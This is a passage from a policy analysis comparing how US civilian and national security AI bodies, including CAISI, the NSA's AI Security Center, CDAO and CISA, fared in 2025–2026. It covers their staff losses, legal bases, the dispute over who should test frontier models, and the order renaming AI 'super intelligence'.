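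The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. It pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisory council. The Force is meant to coordinate federal AI policy and contacts with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. In September Trump had asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration had not explained how it would check compliance, which a testing center could do.

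### Should the NSA or the civilian center run the tests?

The NSA's best argument for testing frontier models is its knowledge of hacking. Its staff defend the government's most sensitive networks and break into foreign ones, so they can tell whether a model has found a serious attack or one that only looks impressive. They also have secret intelligence about what foreign hackers can already do. This matters because a model is more dangerous if it gives an adversary a new ability than if it offers one the adversary already has.

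Defenders of the civilian center can reply that the NSA doesn't need to control the tests to contribute to them. NSA experts have worked with the center through the TRAINS taskforce since 2024, and the May agreements allow tests in classified settings. But this arrangement works only if the NSA is willing to share what it knows, and the center, with a small budget and no permanent director, is in a poor position to insist that it does.

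Another argument for the NSA is that published results can help attackers, for example by showing which model is best at finding flaws in a particular kind of software. Testers can avoid much of this danger by publishing how often a safeguard failed but not the method that defeated it. Secret testing also has risks. The Congressional Research Service noted that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract hostile actors. Either body would face this risk, though the NSA is presumably better at keeping spies out.

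The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It uses software flaws to gather intelligence, so when a model finds a new one, the agency may be tempted to keep it secret instead of having it fixed. Trump's order partly addresses this by creating a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, and the NSA advises it.

One argument for the civilian center is the range of risks. Uren points out that developers also worry about biological and chemical weapons, which are not the NSA's specialty. He thinks the intelligence agencies should help to assess models but should not control the whole process, because no single agency has all the expertise. CAISI doesn't either, but it already brings the other agencies together, including the Energy Department's laboratories, which have expertise in nuclear weapons.

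Budd's argument from open science is also strong in principle. Outside researchers can find mistakes in a published test and reuse its methods, and businesses can use the results to choose safer models. But the civilian center has not been able to publish its tests since June, and unless the White House lets it resume, they will remain hardly more open to the public than the NSA's.

Developers' trust matters because the system is voluntary. Budd called NIST's experts a "trusted resource" for AI companies, and OpenAI asked the government to strengthen CAISI shortly before the halt to publication. Companies have also given the center models with their safeguards removed, which is better evidence of trust than praise. A skeptic would answer that companies like a tester that can't block their releases. Their support is a good reason to expect the center to keep getting access, but it doesn't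 show that the center is strict enough.

On balance, the NSA has the better claim to lead classified tests of hacking ability, while the civilian center should handle most of the rest, including public reporting. Budd and Uren both favor roughly this kind of cooperation. Moving all the tests to the NSA would not protect them from politics, since Trump fired the agency's director in 2025 without giving a public reason.

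### What the civilian center still does

The center kept its mandate to test models. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page last revised on 30 September 2026, still lists testing, evaluation, guidelines and standards among the agency's AI work. Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber abilities, so the center still has the task, assigned by the AI Action Plan, of evaluating models for biological, chemical and nuclear risks. There is no public sign that it has lost its agreements with the five developers, and it can still share results with other agencies.

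It is difficult to measure how much of this work continues. NIST's figure of more than 40 evaluations dates from May, before publication stopped and Fall resigned.

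## What the cases share and what explains the differences

All six bodies still existed in early December 2026, so survival does not distinguish the civilian ones from the national security ones. The other indicators vary more. In the table, "held" means a body kept roughly what it had in January 2025 or gained more, "weakened" means it lost some of what it had, and "lost" means those in power took most of it away.

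| Indicator | CAISI | AI Security Center | CDAO | Pentagon test office | CISA | ODNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Held | Held | Held | Held | Held | Held |
| Name | Changed twice | Changed once | Changed once | Held | Held | Held |
| Mandate | Weakened | Held | Held, except for responsible AI | Weakened | Held | Weakened |
| Leadership | Lost | Unknown | Weakened | Lost | Weakened | Weakened |
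| Staff | Unknown | Unknown | Weakened | Lost | Weakened | Weakened |
| Money | Unknown | Unknown | Held | Weakened | Weakened | Unknown |
| Freedom to publish | Weakened | Held | Weakened | Weakened | Held | Weakened |

The grades don't divide along civilian and national security lines. CAISI's record looks most like that of the Pentagon test office. Both check other people's products, and both lost leaders and some of their freedom to publish.

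The AI Security Center's column has the best grades, but three of the seven are unknown. A column for the whole NSA would show "lost" under leadership, because Trump fired the director. Only the AI Security Center and CISA kept their freedom to publish, and they have mostly issued technical advice that nobody in power had a reason to stop.

CAISI's grade for publishing is a judgment call. The Associated Press found in early November that the center had not resumed publishing its research after officials halted it in June. But NIST's web page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after news of the halt. The assessment's title still uses the name CAISI, which suggests that staff finished the work before the autumn renaming.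 Either the halt had exceptions or someone relaxed it. NIST is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the center's draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. So the center can apparently publish methods and at least some findings on Chinese models. There is no sign that it has published an evaluation focused on a new American model since June.

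### Staff losses and their denominators

Most of the available staff numbers describe parent agencies. No public count exists for CAISI, the AI Security Center or CDAO.

| Workforce | Before | Lost | Share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal civilians, net of hiring | 2.3 million | 219,000 | 10% | 2025 |
| Federal civilians, departures only | 2.3 million | 322,000 | 14% | 2025 |
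| NSA, whole workforce | About 39,000 | About 2,000 | 5% | To about the end of 2025; the 39,000 includes military personnel |
| NSA, civilians only | Roughly 19,000 to 25,000 | About 2,000 | 8 to 11% | Same departures, with a total inferred from the 8% target |
| NIST | Roughly 3,400 | More than 700 | 21% | To early 2026 |
| CISA | 3,292 | Nearly 1,000 | 30% | To August 2026 |
| ODNI | Nearly 2,000 | About 900 | 45% | February 2025 to July 2026 |
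| Pentagon test office, civilian posts | 126 | 81 | 64% | May 2025 to January 2026 |

The figure for ODNI assumes that the office reached its planned size of 1,300 and then lost the 200 people shown in the data Congress received in July. If Bill Pulte's unconfirmed claim was right, the loss was about 55%.

The civilian rate is the right one to use for the NSA, and it is slightly lower than the 14% of federal civilians who left. The usual federal average of about 10% is not comparable because it subtracts the 102,000 people whom agencies hired in 2025, according to the American University School of Public Affairs, while the NSA's figure of 2,000 departures does not subtract new hires.

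This is the only comparison of staff losses that favors the claim about national security status, but the gap is just three to six percentage points and depends on anonymous sources. CISA, ODNI and the test office all lost a far larger share of their staff than the average. The losses at CISA and ODNI took place over more than a year, but even when spread evenly over that period, they exceed 14% a year at both agencies.

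### What Congress wrote into law

Trump's February 2025 order prioritized layoffs at offices without a basis in statute, so legal basis is an obvious possible explanation for the differences in what each unit lost.

| Body | Legal basis | What it settles | What it leaves to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | A Commerce Department decision of 2023 | Nothing in permanent law | Whether the center exists, and what it does |
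| AI Security Center | Defense authorization act for 2025 | Existence until at least December 2027, place within the NSA, two functions | Staff, money, leader and publications |
| CDAO | A provision of the 2019 defense act, plus Pentagon memos | A basis for a central AI office | Whom it reports to and how it is organized |
| Pentagon test office | 1983 law | Existence, and direct reporting to Congress and the secretary | Number of staff |
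| CISA | 2018 law | Existence and main missions | Number of staff, and whether there is an AI team |
| ODNI | 2004 law | Existence and coordinating role | Overall size |

The main effect of the AI Security Center's statute was to make the center harder to close, because General Nakasone had already announced the center fifteen months before Biden signed the 2025 defense act. Biden signed it four weeks before he left office. The act required the NSA's director to establish the center within 90 days, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*. The director can't close the center until late December 2027, three years after the act became law. At least six months before closing it, the director must also send the congressional intelligence committees a report giving the reasons, but the committees can't veto the closure.

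The act directs the center to write guidance on countering techniques for manipulating AI systems or extracting information about them, and to promote secure adoption of AI. The director may add other jobs. AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024) summarizes an earlier Senate version that would also have given the center a research test bed, access to companies' proprietary models for qualified researchers, and a duty to coordinate with NIST. None of these additions is in the enacted text.

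In December 2025 Congress also required the NSA's director to write and update guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). The director can issue the guidance at a classified level, so the public may not see all of it.

The NSA's newer power to judge frontier models has a weaker legal basis because it comes from Executive Order 14409, which any president can revoke as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's order.

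The two centers founded in autumn 2023 thus differed in legal basis as well as security status, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of security status. The statute is still hard to credit with saving the NSA's center, since nobody is known to have tried to close it. CAISI survived an actual threat without a statute, though the lack of one hurt it by letting Lutnick rewrite its mandate in a press statement.

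### Why statutes did not save the staff

CISA, ODNI and the test office had all been established by law years before they lost between 30% and 64% of their staff or posts. Those laws evidently did not set staffing levels. Some of the departures at CISA were resignations, and a law establishing an agency doesn't stop its employees from accepting an offer to leave.

Congress and the courts can step in, but both are slow. The American University study found that judges often blocked the administration's workforce policies only temporarily. The Supreme Court then stopped several lower-court orders to rehire workers or halt large layoffs. Congress quietly rejected most of Trump's deepest budget cuts, but many people had already left the jobs that money would pay for.

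A statute for an agency does not necessarily cover the agency's programs. CISA supports a widely used system for tracking software vulnerabilities. In June 2026, legislators planned to write that role into law after a contracting failure the year before, according to *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). They probably would not have needed to do this if CISA's 2018 law had already secured the program.

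Narrow statutory provisions seem to work better than general ones. When Kathleen Hicks created CDAO in 2021, she placed the department's Chief Data Officer under it for daily work. But according to the Congressional Research Service, she left that officer's formal reporting line through the chief information officer because an earlier defense act required it. The Defense Innovation Unit's director kept a direct line to Hegseth for a similar reason. The Service suggested that Congress could also set CDAO's reporting line in law.

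Congress can change or repeal even a precise statute. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the committee reported in May, has a separate title on ODNI. It covers the appointment of the office's deputy and assistant directors and would repeal at least one existing provision. ODNI had few defenders in either party, so its statute was less secure than its age might suggest.

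### The bill to authorize CAISI

On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Republican Jay Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law. The bill would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026.

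Obernolte called the funding in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which would have given the center slightly more than its British counterpart. He withdrew the amendment because he did not yet know how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but didn't want the dispute to endanger the bill.

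The committee vote is the latest reported step. Obernolte has also been working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a broader draft that would put CAISI in statute and override many state AI laws. Combining the two could help if it wins the draft more supporters, but it also ties a popular testing center to a much more contentious proposal.

If the bill passed, a Commerce Secretary could no longer close the center by announcement. Its funding would still depend on the appropriations committees each year, because an authorization only permits Congress to spend. The provisions that Roll Call describes do not cover who leads the center or whether it can publish, the two areas where CAISI lost most in 2026. A law modeled on the test office's, with a duty to report directly to Congress, would come closer to fixing the problem but would not fix it completely, since the test office's reports disappeared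 from its website despite that law.

### Which agencies lost the most

Across the government, the administration seems to have cut agencies it disliked more deeply than those it favored. Besides USAID, the American University study lists three disfavored agencies that lost much of their staff in 2025: the Federal Student Aid Office (46%), the Minority Business Development Agency (51%), and the Council on Environmental Quality (51%). The Department of Veterans Affairs, which Trump favored, lost 6%.

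The contrast is striking, but it comes from selected examples, and an agency that has lost half its staff is easy to label disfavored in hindsight. A stronger test would check whether pre-2025 ratings of agencies' politics predict the losses better than size, age or function does. The examples are also a poor guide to small units inside large departments, as CISA's losses show.

National security work did not reliably protect employees elsewhere either. Early in 2025, officials dismissed National Nuclear Security Administration staff who oversaw the nuclear arsenal, apparently by accident, and members of both parties objected. The mistake suggests that the people running the cuts often didn't know what an office did, so a national security exemption would have protected employees only if someone recognized that it applied to them.

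Some agencies brought staff back after services visibly failed. The Education Department's civil rights office recalled 200 employees when its backlog grew, and the General Services Administration rehired about 285 of the 600 to 700 people it had laid off. CISA's plan to hire more than 300 people and Jay Clayton's attempt to bring staff back to ODNI fit this pattern. Safety testers are less likely to be recalled this way because a fault they would have caught may not appear for years, while a backlog shows up within months.

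Trump has also made some career officials easier to dismiss. Executive Order 14171 created a job category called Schedule Policy/Career for posts that influence policy. Officials in these posts lose most protections against dismissal and can be fired for failing to carry out administration policies faithfully. The government initially expected to move about 50,000 posts into the category. It is unclear whether any of them are in the AI units. A senior CAISI scientist in such a post would be roughly as exposed to removal as an NSA official whose clearance the president can revoke.

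### The Genesis Mission and other programs the president wanted

Several civilian AI programs grew, which suggests that national security status was not the main protection. The largest is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The White House put the Energy Secretary in charge and told the Energy Department to build a research platform that combines the government's supercomputers and scientific data with AI that can help run experiments. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the administration now calls the mission a flagship that unites 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the national laboratories.

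The program has moved beyond announcements. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Energy Department recently made new awards under it. The 12 projects listed for the department's Office of Science include an AI system for reasoning about what lies underground. The amount of new money the program has received is harder to establish, so its clearest growth is in its duties and its standing with the president.

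The National Science Foundation is a clearer example of a civilian agency than the Energy Department, which also builds nuclear weapons. Kelley (2026) reports in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* that the foundation launched a center in September 2026 to give researchers more access to computing power and other resources for developing AI. In June, the House Science Committee had voted 29 to 0 to put a related program, the National AI Research Resource, into law. That program began as a pilot under Biden, which did not prevent it from continuing.

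The most useful comparison is between three NIST centers under the same Commerce Secretary. On 4 August 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it was joining the Genesis Mission with two efforts to be run through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure. That same week, CAISI had no permanent director and was under instructions not to publish its model reviews. The other two centers were helping industry and infrastructure use AI, while CAISI's job was to identify its risks.

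Favor with the president is therefore a much better explanation than security status for which programs expanded, but it explains staff losses less well. CDAO was favored and still lost many of its senior people, partly because the government-wide resignation offers applied there too.

### Size, age, function and distrust

Among the bodies with usable figures, the smaller ones generally lost a larger share of their staff. The test office lost 64% of its 126 civilian posts, and the rates were progressively lower at ODNI, CISA, NIST and the NSA, which is the largest. This may be because one order can remove most of a small office, while a large agency needs staff to keep its daily operations running. But CAISI, which is tiny, seems to have kept most of its staff in 2025, and CISA lost a larger share than NIST although the two were about the same size. The pattern might also come from the choice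 of cases, since a small office attracts national attention mainly when something drastic happens to it.

An office's age explains little about what happened to it. New offices were at greater risk in early 2025 because many of their employees were on probation, but the AI Safety Institute escaped the mass dismissals when it was little over a year old. The test office lost most of its posts despite being more than forty years old.

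A unit's function explains the differences better, especially when comparing units within one organization, which have the same security status and leaders. Hegseth's department expanded Maven but stopped requesting money for CDAO's Responsible AI Division. Tulsi Gabbard closed ODNI's long-range forecasting group and dismantled its center on foreign influence, but the cuts of June 2026 left the National Counterterrorism Center, ODNI's biggest component, largely unaffected. At CISA, the administration wanted to abolish the election security program and spend more on protecting infrastructure.

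Work was vulnerable if it could delay something the administration wanted to build or buy, or contradict something the president had said. This did not include all safety or testing work. Lutnick celebrated CAISI's tests when they found faults in Chinese models, and Trump gave the NSA new testing duties in 2026. The same distinction explains the NSA center's quiet record.

CISA's AI team is an exception. It worked on defending infrastructure, which the administration said it valued, yet it lost both its chief and its planned hires. Trump's grievance against the agency over the 2020 election better explains CISA's troubles as a whole, though the AI team may simply have been affected by the halt in hiring.

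Personal distrust is also the most likely reason for most of the individual removals. General Haugh, April Falcon Doss and Vinh Nguyen lost their posts at the NSA after activists or officials attacked their loyalties or past work. Collin Burns apparently lost his at CAISI because he had worked for Anthropic. Distrust affected both civilian and national security bodies, and was directed at whole institutions as well as individual leaders. It can also fade quickly. Trump disparaged ODNI in June 2026, but Giella reports that its new director, Clayton, now leads the administration's Super Intelligence Task Force. Distrust does not explain what happened to the test office, since nobody is known to have accused its staff of disloyalty.

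Six cases are too few to measure how much each of these factors matters. There are more explanations than cases with full data, and the explanations overlap. For example, offices that find faults are often ones the president distrusts. The cases also aren't independent, because the NSA, CDAO and the test office all belong to the Defense Department and Hegseth's decisions affected all three. Finally, all six cases come from a single administration, so the record of 2025 and 2026 can't rule out that a president who distrusted the military and liked regulation would produce nearly the opposite ranking.

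### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

Civilian and national security bodies did receive one instruction in common, at the same time. The White House announced that Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The order covered websites, reports, official correspondence and, as Vincent noted, job titles. Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy".

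The new term did not change the technology or the law. Giella points out that the order defines super intelligence by the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people set. A simple program for predicting equipment failures could qualify. In research and industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term.

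Civilian and national security bodies showed no visible difference in whether they complied. NIST had retitled its main AI page by the following day. CAISI became CAISSI, and the NSA's center became the Super Intelligence Security Center. The Pentagon took longer, but on 13 November it renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, with a new logo, a new web address and the mission of an "SI-First" military, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The pressure was just as strong at NASA, a civilian agency with little part in the disputes over AI, where employees described pressure from the administrator himself, according to Dinner's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026).

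Compliance was uneven in the details. The State Department called a project on AI supply chains its flagship effort on super intelligence, then used "AI" four times further down the same page. Half of the 12 Genesis projects from the Energy Department's Office of Science still had "AI" in their names. These look like oversights rather than resistance, since rewriting every document takes time.

In June 2025, Lutnick singled out one office, removed the word "safety" from its name and changed its mandate in the same announcement. The renamings of autumn 2026, by contrast, barely changed the mandates. CAISSI's web page still lists much the same tasks that Lutnick had set out, with "SI" in place of "AI", and the NSA kept its center's mission. A new name is therefore weak evidence of political interference unless the work also changes.

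Around the same time, the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office stopped naming most of its leaders online, which Trump's order did not require. A former military official told Vincent that secrecy about systems so deeply embedded in military networks creates "a real risk" of misuse. The website redesign may only have been an occasion for removing the names, but their removal affected outsiders more than the new title did.

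The order also applies only to documents that aren't part of the law, so the NSA's center is still called the Artificial Intelligence Security Center in the 2025 defense act. If Obernolte's bill passed in its June form, CAISI would likewise have a legal name with "AI" in it that only Congress could change.
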